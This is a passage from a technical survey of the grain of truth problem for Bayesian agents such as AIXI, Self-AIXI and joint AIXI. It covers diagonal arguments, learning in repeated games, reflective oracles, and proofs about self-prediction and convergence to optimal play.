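with probability 1 on the histories that $\pi$ produces. This step needs bounded rewards and the same policy $\pi$ in both terms, so the agent must know how it will act later. The result also covers only the policy that the agent follows. Its estimates for other policies can stay wrong forever, a problem that a later section takes up.

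### What changes when the agent predicts its actions

Suppose the agent uses a second mixture, $\zeta$, to predict its own actions, as Self-AIXI does. Its belief about a whole history is now a product of $\zeta$ and $\xi$, and the ratio between belief and truth becomes

$$\frac{\zeta(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})}{\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})}\times\frac{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}$$

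The agent's factors no longer cancel. The standard argument keeps the ratio above a fixed positive number only if $\zeta$ dominates the agent's actual policy $\pi$, just as $\xi$ must dominate $\mu$. If $\zeta$ does dominate $\pi$, the rest of the proof holds. For example, if actions are binary and the policy and environment are deterministic with a weight of 1/1024 each, the agent makes at most 20 mistakes about its actions and percepts combined.

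But the agent calculates $\pi$ from $\zeta$ and $\xi$, so changing the hypotheses can also change the policy they must include. The proof needs a class of policies that contains the best policies for mixtures over that same class. Finding a reasonably large class of this kind is the grain of truth problem.

### The diagonal argument

A simple construction in Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) shows why large classes tend to exclude their own predictors. It starts with any computable program $p$ that predicts the next bit of a sequence, and builds a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what $p$ predicts from the earlier bits. The predictor is wrong at every step, yet the sequence is computable, since a program can generate it by running $p$ and flipping each answer.

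Giving probabilities instead of definite predictions does not help. Suppose a computable belief $Q$ dominated every computable probability measure. A program could estimate $Q$'s probabilities for the next bit and always choose a bit with a probability of at most 0.6. (At least one of the two bits has a probability of at most 0.5, and the margin allows for errors in the estimates.) After $t$ steps, $Q$ would give the resulting sequence $z$ a probability of at most $0.6^t$. But $z$ is computable, so the measure that gives it probability 1 is computable too, and dominance requires some constant $c>0$ with

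$$c\le Q(z_{1:t})\le0.6^{t}\quad\text{for every }t$$

No such constant exists. If $c$ were 1/1024, for example, the inequality would fail at step 14. So a belief that dominates all computable measures cannot be computable.

Solomonoff's prior $M$ avoids the contradiction because it is incomputable. One can still define a sequence that always takes the bit with lower probability under $M$, but no ordinary program can generate it, so the convergence guarantee for $M$ does not cover it.

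Legg also shows that the sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor itself, because flipping its predictions takes only a short, fixed piece of extra code. A predictor that can learn every computable sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about $n$ bits. The same reasoning applies to limits on time or memory, since flipping a bit takes very little of either, so the difficulty is not limited to incomputable ideals.

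If an agent's self-model $\zeta$ is computable, it fails to dominate some computable policies, possibly including the agent's own. If $\zeta$ dominates all computable policies, it is incomputable, so the policy the agent derives from it may be incomputable too.

### Why AIXI is outside its own class

AIXI has the second problem. Its hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, but its policy is not, because AIXI has to compare values whose estimates can move both up and down. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that, because the interaction history includes AIXI's actions, the process that generates it is outside AIXI's hypothesis class.

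AIXI's behavior may still be easy to predict in some environments. In the machine with two levers from the first section, for example, AIXI might settle on the left lever forever, which a very short program could predict. But no theorem guarantees such simple behavior in every environment.

Enlarging the class does not solve the problem by itself. If we add hypotheses powerful enough to describe AIXI, the mixture over the larger class becomes harder to compute, and the agent that plans with this mixture may again be outside the class. The class of all policies contains every agent, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* points out that this class is uncountable and that no single belief dominates all of it.

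Without a grain of truth, an agent can still predict well in some cases. Leike gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is an incomputable number. $M$ does not dominate this process and never fully merges with it. $M$ gives probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly that number, although the event is certain. But $M$ does dominate every coin whose probability of heads is a fraction, and some fractions are arbitrarily close to the true number. As a result, its predictions for the next few tosses are accurate except in a vanishing share of time steps. The class need not contain such useful approximations to an agent's own policy. A small difference in value can switch the policy from one action to another, so a good approximation to its calculations may still predict the wrong action.

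### The same problem between two players

Game theorists ran into this difficulty when they asked whether rational players could learn to predict one another. In a repeated game, each player's environment contains the other players, who are also forming beliefs and choosing best responses.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the main positive result in 1993. In their setting, players repeat the same game forever and observe all past actions. Each knows their own payoffs, has beliefs about the others' strategies, and maximizes expected discounted reward under those beliefs. If every player's belief satisfies absolute continuity with respect to the actual course of play, the players eventually behave almost as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. The players do not need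 to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

The reasoning follows the single-agent proof. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, each player's predictions merge with the truth. Each player chooses a best response to those predictions, so its choice is nearly a best response to what the others will do.

The theorem does not show how to find beliefs that satisfy its condition. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Their example uses the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed time, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The class also includes the strategy with no fixed time, which cooperates forever unless the opponent defects. The best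 response to any mixture of these strategies is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first. This response is also in the class, so the class has a grain of truth. Two Bayesian players with such beliefs end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, the best response to a mixture that includes tit-for-tat is no longer in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

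Matching pennies shows the conflict more directly. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the pennies match, and player 2 gets the same reward if they differ. If player 1 thinks heads is more likely, she does best by showing heads. If player 2 has learned to predict her, player 2 will show tails, and in each later round will again show the side she thinks less likely. Player 2's best response is therefore the diagonal sequence for player 1's beliefs. If player 1 could predict that sequence, she would change her actions, and player 2's predictions would fail instead.

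John Nachbar turned this conflict into impossibility theorems in 1997 and 2005. They cover games such as matching pennies, in which a player who must commit to an action first does worse than one who can respond to the other's action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* summarizes them as a list of conditions that no class of strategies can satisfy together:

- **Learnability:** Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
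- **Caution and symmetry:** The class remains the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- **Purity:** For some $\varepsilon>0$, every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class that only takes actions to which the random strategy gives a probability above $\varepsilon$.
- **Consistency:** Each player always has an $\varepsilon$-best response in the class.

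The contradiction appears in matching pennies when player 1 uses a strategy $\pi$ from the class. By purity, $\pi$ has a deterministic counterpart $\pi'$. By symmetry, player 2 may use a strategy that always shows the opposite of what $\pi'$ would show. Player 2's strategy is deterministic, so once player 1 learns to predict it, she could win almost every round. But $\pi$ still takes the same action as $\pi'$ with probability above $\varepsilon$, and loses whenever it does. So $\pi$ falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best response, which contradicts consistency.

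Random play could avoid this problem, but a Bayesian player has a reason to toss a coin only if both actions have exactly the same expected reward. If both players do toss fair coins, neither can exploit the other, and each can correctly predict a probability of 0.5. Foster and Young show in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) how fragile this equality of rewards is when players are uncertain about each other's payoffs.

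Suppose player 1's reward for matching on heads is 0.99 instead of 1. She is now indifferent only if she believes that player 2 plays heads with probability $1/1.99\approx0.5025$. Player 2 does not know her exact payoff, so he has no reason to play heads with exactly that probability. If nature draws small changes to the payoffs from a continuous range, the chance that a player's beliefs make her exactly indifferent is zero. Rational players then choose definite actions, and any player who could predict those actions would exploit them, which would change the opponent's behavior and make the prediction wrong. Foster and Young prove that in such games, the predicted probabilities differ substantially from the true ones for a positive fraction of the time, whatever learning rule the players use.

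These theorems are consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's result, which assumes the condition that is hard to satisfy. The theorems depend on their own assumptions, notably purity and payoffs that vary over a continuous range. The reflective oracles in the next section avoid both.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to make AIXI predict itself is to drop the distinction between actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyze such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies a single universal mixture $\xi_U$ to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, so the same programs are used to predict both its actions and its percepts. It then plans with the conditional probabilities $\xi_U(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$.

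Actions then change the agent's beliefs about the world. Suppose joint AIXI gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Hypothesis A gives the action "left" a probability of 0.9 and predicts a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. Hypothesis B gives "left" a probability of 0.1 and always predicts a reward of 0. Going left would raise A's weight to 0.9, and going right would lower it to 0.1, so joint AIXI expects a reward of 0.9 from left and 0.1 from right. It prefers left, although the action does not affect the reward under either hypothesis. Ordinary AIXI would expect 0.5 from both actions, because its actions never shift its weights. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI's reasoning as a form of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what it reveals.

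The standard proof doesn't apply to joint AIXI, because its policy may be outside the class over which $\xi_U$ is a mixture. Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. They tested an environment in which each percept copies the previous action.

The relevant mathematics came from a classification problem. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked whether Solomonoff's method could learn to label images when the labels follow a simple rule but the images follow no computable pattern. In their simplest version, every even-numbered bit of a sequence copies the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. They proved that for some choices of the odd bits, the probability that $M$ gives to the correct even bit does not converge to 1. Those choices must be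 incomputable, because otherwise the whole sequence would be computable and dominance would guarantee convergence.

If the odd bits are actions and the even bits are percepts, this result means that, for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the percept will copy the action, and the product of its probabilities for the correct percepts goes to zero. By contrast, ordinary AIXI's mixture gives the copying environment a positive weight, so the corresponding product never falls below that weight, whatever the actions are.

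A small change to the belief, called normalization, removes this failure. The probabilities that $M$ gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalization divides each of them by their sum, so 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalized version learns every computable pattern of this kind, even if the rest of the sequence is arbitrary. Specifically, suppose a program always halts and, for each bit, either predicts it correctly or declines to predict. If the program makes infinitely many predictions, the normalized probability of the bits it predicts converges to 1.

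Their proof considers the programs that continue the sequence with a wrong bit. Because the pattern is computable, a machine can follow each program's output and stop it at the first violation. The programs that violate the pattern at a given point therefore have no more weight, up to a constant factor, than programs that print one finite string and halt. For every infinite sequence, as the beginning gets longer, the weight of the programs that print it and halt shrinks to zero relative to the weight of all programs that print it, so the wrong bit's probability goes to zero.

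This last step also works without normalization. So the unnormalized belief fails because it keeps leaving a substantial probability that no percept will follow, not because it expects the wrong percept. For example, it might assign 0.7 to the correct percept and 0.0001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.2999 for no percept. Normalization would raise the 0.7 to more than 0.999.

Wyeth and Hutter use this result to show that joint AIXI with a normalized belief learns to predict any deterministic, lower semicomputable environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. This guarantee is weaker than the one for ordinary AIXI because it sets no limit on the number of mistakes, such as the limit of 10 in the example above, and does not cover random environments. Wyeth and Hutter think it probably does not extend to random environments, but the question is open.

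It is also unknown whether the original, unnormalized joint AIXI ever fails on the actions it chooses. The negative result relies on a specially constructed sequence of actions, whereas joint AIXI chooses actions by planning for reward. It may never produce a sequence that its belief fails to predict. A proof that it never does would have to use specific facts about how joint AIXI chooses, because no guarantee can hold for all action sequences.

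## Reflective oracles: a model class that contains its own predictor

An agent that predicts its own actions needs a class of hypotheses that includes the predictor built from that class. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that no deterministic oracle, such as one that reveals which programs halt, can provide such a class. No program that uses a deterministic oracle can compute the best predictor over all the programs that use it.

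Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a way around this in 2015. Their reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may use the same oracle, and it answers some of these questions at random. It also prevents the infinite regress that occurs when two players try to predict each other by running each other's programs. Player 1 simulates player 2, who simulates player 1, and neither finishes. With the oracle, each can learn what the other's program would do without running it.

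### What the oracle answers

The programs are probabilistic Turing machines, which can toss coins as they run. A query consists of a machine $T$, a history $x$ and a threshold $p$, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. The question is whether $T$, given $x$ and access to this same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and the oracle replies 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Let $\lambda_T(1\mid x)$ and $\lambda_T(0\mid x)$ be the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 or 0. They may add up to less than 1, because $T$ may run forever. The oracle is reflective if, for every $T$ and $x$, there is a number $q$ with

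$$\lambda_T(1\mid x)\;\le\;q\;\le\;1-\lambda_T(0\mid x)$$

such that the oracle always replies 1 when $p<q$ and always replies 0 when $p>q$. When $p=q$, it may reply at random, with any probability of replying 1.

If $T$ always halts, $q$ is the probability that it outputs 1. For a machine that outputs the result of a fair coin toss, the oracle returns 1 at a threshold of 0.49, 0 at a threshold of 0.51, and either at 0.5. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, $q$ can be any number from 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how the oracle divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs. This division, called completion, gives every machine a proper probability distribution over outputs, with probability $q$ on 1 and $1-q$ on 0.

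A program can find $q$ by binary search, starting with a threshold of 1/2 and moving up or down according to the oracle's reply. Ten queries narrow $q$ to an interval less than 0.001 wide. If a threshold equals $q$, the random reply may send the search either way, but the search still converges to $q$. Because the search never runs the machine, it also works for machines that would run forever.

### A program that contradicts the oracle

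Programs can obtain their own source code, so a program can query the oracle about itself. Let $D$ be a program that queries the oracle on whether $D$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle had to give a definite answer, either answer would be wrong.

Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle replies 1. $D$ outputs 1 exactly when the reply is 0, so $q=1-r$. There are three cases:

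- If $q>1/2$, the oracle must always reply 1. Then $r=1$ and $q=0$, which is a contradiction.
- If $q<1/2$, the oracle must always reply 0. Then $r=0$ and $q=1$, which is also a contradiction.
- If $q=1/2$, the threshold equals $q$ and the oracle may reply at random. Since $q=1-r$, it must reply 1 with probability 1/2.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers $D$'s query with a fair coin toss, and $D$'s output is also a fair coin toss. If $D$'s query used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the only consistent solution would be $q=0.3$, and the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.7.

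Other programs have several consistent solutions. For example, a program could ask the same question about itself but output the reply unchanged, so that $q=r$. The oracle could then always reply 1, always reply 0, or toss a fair coin, so there is more than one reflective oracle.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem. Imagine an infinite table that lists, for every query, a probability that the oracle replies 1. For every machine at every stage of its computation, the table also lists a probability that the machine will output 1. Two rules say how to revise any such table:

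- **Queries:** The new entry is 1 if the threshold is below the machine's listed probability, 0 if it is above, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal.
- **Machines:** If the machine is about to output a bit, the new entry is that bit. If it is about to toss a coin or consult the oracle, the new entry is the average of the entries for its possible next stages, weighted by their listed probabilities.

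A table that is one of its own permitted revisions describes a reflective oracle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions in 1952, guarantees that such a table exists. Repeated revision may never reach it, because the entry for the program $D$ could alternate between 0 and 1 forever. One of the theorem's conditions is that the average of any two permitted revisions is also permitted. The oracle needs random replies to meet this condition. If it had to give a definite reply when the threshold equals $q$, the entries 0 and 1 would be permitted but not their average.

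The same proof shows why the oracle's entry for a machine that runs forever can take any value. The entry only has to match the entry for the machine's next stage, which only has to match the one after that, and so on without end.

The fixed-point theorem gives no method for finding the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein supplied a search procedure whose answers converge to a reflective oracle. The procedure lists all queries. A partial oracle at level $k$ answers only the first $k$, using probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. At level 3, each of the three queries has nine possible probabilities, so there are 729 partial oracles. To test one, the procedure runs the machines in its queries for $k$ steps each and checks whether their output probabilities already contradict an answer. The test takes finite time, and a rounded version of a true reflective oracle always passes.

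The search moves from level to level, changing the earlier answers by less and less, and backtracks when no partial oracle at the next level passes. Since a reflective oracle exists, its rounded versions form an infinite path. Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the search returns to any level only finitely often, and its answers converge. But a later failure may always force another change, so the oracle is limit-computable but not computable.

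Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also proved that no single program can decide halting with the help of every reflective oracle. If one could, a second program could use it to calculate how the limit-computable oracle would answer a question about the second program, without asking the oracle that question, and then do the opposite. Since this calculation involves no randomness, no answer would be consistent with what the second program does.

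### The predictor belongs to the class

For a given reflective oracle, the hypothesis class consists of the completed distributions $\bar\lambda_T$ of all machines $T$ that can use the oracle. This class contains every computable probability measure. Completion turns every machine, even one that runs forever, into a valid hypothesis, so a list of all machines is also a list of all hypotheses.

The class also contains a mixture of its own members. If the weights $w_T$ are computable and add up to 1, a machine can sample from this mixture by estimating each hypothesis's probabilities with binary search, averaging them, and tossing coins to produce a symbol with the resulting probability. The proof is harder for weights like Solomonoff's, which add up to less than 1 and which programs can approximate only from below. The mixture's prediction for the next symbol is then a ratio whose estimates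 can move both up and down.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* solves this with a machine $Q$ that uses its own source code. Let $\xi$ be the completed distribution of $Q$. After a history $h$, $Q$ outputs the symbol $a$ with probability

$$\lambda_Q(a\mid h)=\sum_T w_T\,\frac{\bar\lambda_T(h)}{\xi(h)}\,\bar\lambda_T(a\mid h)$$

$Q$ gets the value of $\xi(h)$ by asking the oracle about itself, so it never has to simulate itself. Completion never lowers the probability of an output, and therefore

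$$\xi(ha)\;\ge\;\xi(h)\,\lambda_Q(a\mid h)\;=\;\sum_T w_T\,\bar\lambda_T(ha)$$

So $\xi$ dominates every hypothesis in the class, and it is itself in the class.

The diagonal argument of the previous section does not rule this out. A program can use the oracle to output whichever bit appears less likely under $\xi$, so that $\xi$ gives the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $0.6^t$. This would contradict dominance only if the program always produced the same sequence, but its output varies. If the program's weight is 1/1024, it produces any given 30-bit output with probability below 0.00023. The program tosses no coins, so all this randomness comes from the oracle's replies.

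### The optimal policy belongs to the class

An agent needs the oracle to complete actions and percepts separately, and Wyeth and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. With it, an agent can estimate the value of each action under $\xi$ as accurately as it likes, because rewards are bounded and the distant future has little weight. But if two actions have exactly equal value, no finite estimate can confirm the tie, and an agent that waits until one action is clearly better will never act. Such ties are one reason why AIXI is not even limit-computable.

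The oracle removes this problem. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be the values of two actions, and build a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\big)$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes $\alpha$ if the reply is 1 and $\beta$ if it is 0. For example, if $\alpha$ is worth 0.6 and $\beta$ is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the probability is 1/2 and the reply may be random, but both actions are then optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares them in pairs. The resulting policy is exactly optimal under $\xi$, and a machine with the oracle can carry it out.

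In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to define a reflective version of AIXI. Its hypotheses are the environments that oracle machines can generate, including environments that contain other reflective AIXI agents. Using the oracle to compare actions in the same way also places Self-AIXI's policy in the class that Self-AIXI uses to predict itself.

### Players who predict each other

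Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano first applied reflective oracles to games played only once. In matching pennies, for example, each player's program asks the oracle which side does better against the other's program, and shows that side. If player 1 showed heads with probability above 1/2, player 2 would always show tails. Player 1 would then always show tails too, a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 fails in the same way, so both players must show heads with probability exactly 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The moves are random because the oracle answers randomly when the two sides do equally well, so neither program tosses a coin.

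Wyeth and colleagues extend this to every computable game with any number of players, including games that never end. Each such game has programs that are best responses to one another, even after histories that have no chance of occurring.

These players know each other's programs, but Kalai and Lehrer's players must learn each other's strategies. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that the players' beliefs do not rule out what the players actually do, and reflective oracles provide such beliefs. Suppose each player predicts the others with a mixture that dominates all strategies computable with the oracle, and then plays a best response. The best response is also computable with the oracle, so every player's belief has a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that in any computable repeated game with known rules, the players eventually behave almost as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash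 equilibrium. They note that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein suggested this result in 2016 without proving it.

Nachbar's impossibility theorems do not apply to this class because it violates his purity condition, which requires every random strategy to have a deterministic counterpart. Consider a strategy that, at each step $t$, queries the oracle for the action the $t$-th machine on the list is more likely to take, and takes the opposite action. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list. If it is the $t$-th machine, the contrary strategy is certain to act differently from it at step $t$, so the contrary strategy has no deterministic counterpart.

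Foster and Young's theorem assumes payoffs drawn from a continuous range. A randomly drawn real number is almost never computable, even with a given oracle, so almost all of their games are outside the class. In games within the class, the oracle can complete non-halting machines so that two actions have exactly equal value, which gives the players a reason to randomize. The positive result therefore depends on restricting the payoffs, and it does not show that players could learn to predict each other in Foster and Young's setting.

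### Learning an unknown game

If the players also have to learn the rules of the game, a grain of truth is no longer enough for good play, because a Bayes-optimal player may explore too little. Too short a planning horizon can also prevent good play. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with some universal priors, an agent with a fixed planning horizon never converges to the best response under its own belief, even though that belief has a grain of truth.

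Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore have every player use Thompson sampling, which is asymptotically optimal in mean if the true environment is in the agent's class. Each player's environment consists of the game and the other players, whose policies must therefore be computable with the oracle. Thompson sampling is computable in this way because a player can use the oracle to estimate the weights and find the optimal policy for each environment.

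If $\sigma_i$ is the environment that player $i$ faces and $h_{<t}$ is that player's history, then for every $\varepsilon>0$

$$\Pr\left[V^*_{\sigma_i}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_i}_{\sigma_i}(h_{<t})\ge\varepsilon\right]\to0$$

The probability that each player is playing an $\varepsilon$-best response goes to 1. The players do not need to know the rules at the start, or even that other players exist. The strategies can be limit-computable because some reflective oracles are, and the same strategies work in every computable game.

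Like other guarantees of asymptotic optimality in mean, this one allows an agent to fall into traps and to keep making serious mistakes, provided they become ever rarer. It also does not ensure a good outcome for the players. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who defect forever are playing best responses to each other.

Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior's weights to add up to 1 and to be computable with the oracle. Solomonoff-style weights add up to less than 1, so the step that picks an environment might never finish, which would leave the agent's behavior undefined.

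### Learning rules that cover only part of the data

Most rules an agent could learn predict only part of what it observes. Solomonoff's predictor $M$ can fail to learn such rules. Normalizing $M$ fixes this for deterministic rules, but whether it also does so for random ones is an open question.

Kusum settles both cases for the reflective predictor $\xi$. The theorem is about incomplete models, which here consist of computable lower and upper bounds, $l$ and $u$, on the probability that the next bit is 1. Where a rule makes no prediction, the bounds are 0 and 1. Let $d_t$ be the distance between $\xi$'s forecast at step $t$ and the permitted interval. Then for every process that respects the bounds, computable or not,

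$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^2\Big]\le\frac{\ln2}{2}\,\big(K(l,u)+C\big)$$

Here $K(l,u)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds, and $C$ is a constant. Since the sum is finite, the forecasts converge to the permitted intervals with probability 1.

The proof compares $\xi$ with a corrected version of itself. Suppose the rule permits probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 and $K(l,u)+C$ is 100 bits. Whenever $\xi$ forecasts 0.3, the corrected version forecasts 0.6, the nearest permitted value. This improves the expected logarithmic score by at least $2\times0.3^2=0.18$. Because $\xi$'s forecasts are computable with the oracle, the corrected version is also in the class, and $\xi$ dominates it. The corrected version's total advantage therefore cannot exceed $100\ln2\approx69.3$, so the expected number of forecasts as low as 0.3 is at most about 385. The same proof does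 not work for $M$, because $M$'s forecasts are only limit-computable and the corrected version may be outside $M$'s class.

The theorem also applies to a sequence of alternating actions and percepts. If a computable rule gives the probability of each percept, the reflective predictor learns that rule no matter what process chooses the actions. The theorem does not show whether joint AIXI can also learn the rule in random environments, because the proof depends on the oracle.

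Kusum also shows that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, including one that an adversary builds from its forecasts. For example, if it keeps making forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8, the frequency of ones after those forecasts gets arbitrarily close to that range. This frequency must be a weighted average that gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range.

Conversely, Kusum constructs a predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in its class. The construction changes $\xi$'s forecasts after certain histories so that each changed forecast encodes a probability from another hypothesis. No sequence passes through more than one changed forecast, and the new predictor gives every history at least a third of the probability $\xi$ gives it. Whether $\xi$'s original forecasts are already enough to compute every hypothesis in the class is an open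 question.

### The reflective universal inductor

Completion can make predictions depart from Occam's razor. If machines that never halt hold 10 percent of a predictor's weight, the way the oracle completes them can change the predictor's forecast by up to 0.1 for reasons unrelated to simplicity. This doesn't prevent the predictor from converging to the truth, but it makes its early forecasts partly arbitrary.

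The reflective universal inductor of Meulemans and colleagues avoids this. Its oracle covers a single predictor $\rho$ instead of every machine. Given a history $h$, a bit $b$ and a threshold $p$, the oracle returns whether $\rho(b\mid h)$ is greater than $p$. The predictor $\rho$ is a universal mixture over machines that can use the same oracle, so the definition is still circular, and the oracle may again answer randomly when the probability equals $p$. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior. Machines that run forever without output add nothing to $\rho$'s forecasts.

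Each hypothesis is a whole universe that generates both actions and percepts. In any universe in the class, $\rho$'s predictions merge with the truth, and the class includes universes that contain agents using $\rho$ to plan. When several such agents interact, their behavior approaches a kind of equilibrium that allows for similarities between them.

This approach has two drawbacks. All agents that use the oracle must have the same prior, whereas a reflective oracle allows each agent its own. Machines must also fix a maximum number of oracle queries for each output bit before making the first query. An agent therefore can't compare the values of actions exactly, as the optimal policy above does, because this may take infinitely many queries. It can only look a finite number of steps ahead and choose an action whose value is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best. Meulemans and colleagues let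 the number of steps grow and $\varepsilon$ shrink over time, so the agent approaches optimal planning.

### Which oracle, and at what cost

The results about games assume that all players use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road and get a reward only if they choose the same side. Both may drive on the left under one reflective oracle and on the right under another. If the drivers consulted different oracles, they could each compute a best response correctly and still collide. In general, a player that uses one oracle may be outside the hypothesis class of a player that uses another, and then neither is guaranteed to have a grain of truth.

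Reflective oracles can differ greatly in which probability measures they make computable. For any measure, however hard to compute, some reflective oracle makes it computable. Every computable measure belongs to the class of every reflective oracle, but nobody knows whether any other measure belongs to all of these classes. Players could all arrive at the same oracle by running the same search, but they would first have to agree on the list of queries and the order of the search. It is also unknown whether a given prior determines a unique reflective universal inductor.

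Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that players in general share an oracle. They think the assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that models both itself and its environment, since the agent can use one oracle for both. The convergence results still apply if the real environment uses no oracle. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture might share something like an oracle.

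The search for a reflective oracle also requires far too much computation to carry out. The number of partial oracles rises from 729 at level 3 to about $10^{30}$ at level 10, and level 10 covers only the first ten queries. No program can determine when the answers have settled, so an agent that stops the search early has no bound on its prediction error.

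## When an agent that predicts its own actions is close to optimal

With a reflective oracle, an agent can include its own policy among the policies it uses to predict itself, so its forecasts of its own behavior become accurate on the history it produces. The agent can still behave badly, because it can correctly predict that it will keep making the same mistake. Researchers have studied this problem mainly through Self-AIXI, which chooses each action by forecasting what it will do afterwards.

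### How Self-AIXI chooses

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent designed to replace most of AIXI's planning with learning. AIXI plans its whole future again after every percept. Game-playing programs such as MuZero search some moves ahead and reuse that work by training a neural network to predict which move the search will choose, then using the network to guide later searches. Self-AIXI is an idealized version of this method.

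Percepts update the agent's mixture $\xi$ over a class $\mathcal M$ of environments, and its own actions update its mixture $\zeta$ over a class $\mathcal P$ of policies. Its policy is

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the value, under $\xi$, of taking action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI uses $Q^*_\xi(h,a)$ instead, which assumes optimal later actions.

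A corridor with a reward at the far end shows why optimizing a single action might be enough. At first the agent expects itself to wander at random, but when it happens to stand next to the reward, stepping towards it is clearly best. The agent takes that step, and $\zeta$ learns to predict it. Walking forward from one place further back then looks better than before, because the agent now expects to take the last step too. Each improvement in its actions changes its predictions in a way that leads to the next improvement. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same effect for agents that optimize $k$ steps and leave the rest to a self-model. Once the self-model has learned to predict $k$-step planning, optimizing another $k$ steps amounts to planning $2k$ steps ahead, and the planning horizon keeps growing as this repeats.

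Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI on five small tasks, with one run of 10,000 steps per task. Both programs simulated 500 possible futures before each action. The AIXI version chose the later actions in these simulations at random, while the Self-AIXI version used a learned self-model. Over the last 2,000 steps, the Self-AIXI version earned a higher average reward than the AIXI version in a maze (1.08 versus −1.0), in a task called Tiger (0.5 versus −0.29), and on a small grid (0.24 versus 0). Their rewards did not differ significantly in simplified poker or rock-paper-scissors. These results suggest that a self-model can make search more efficient, but they don't show whether optimizing one action is enough, because both programs searched several steps ahead.

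### The argument that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI

The main theorem compares the two agents by the value they have under the belief $\xi$. It states that for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb E^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\left[V^*_\xi(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\right]\to0$$

AIXI achieves $V^*_\xi$ by definition, so Self-AIXI would eventually do as well as AIXI under their shared belief $\xi$. Even if the theorem holds, Self-AIXI may stay far from the best policy in $\mu$, as AIXI can.

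The proof assumes that $\mathcal M$ contains the true environment and that $\mathcal P$ contains $\pi_S$. The merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then makes $\zeta$'s forecasts accurate on the agent's own history. Since $\zeta$ already expects the action that the agent is about to choose, choosing it gains almost nothing over following $\zeta$:

$$\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)-V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h)\;\to\;0\quad\text{in expectation}$$

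This difference is the one-step gap. The proof must still show that a small one-step gap implies a small gap to the optimum, $\Delta(h)=V^*_\xi(h)-V^\zeta_\xi(h)$. If the one-step gap is $\beta$, then

$$\Delta(h)\;\le\;\beta+\gamma\,\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)$$

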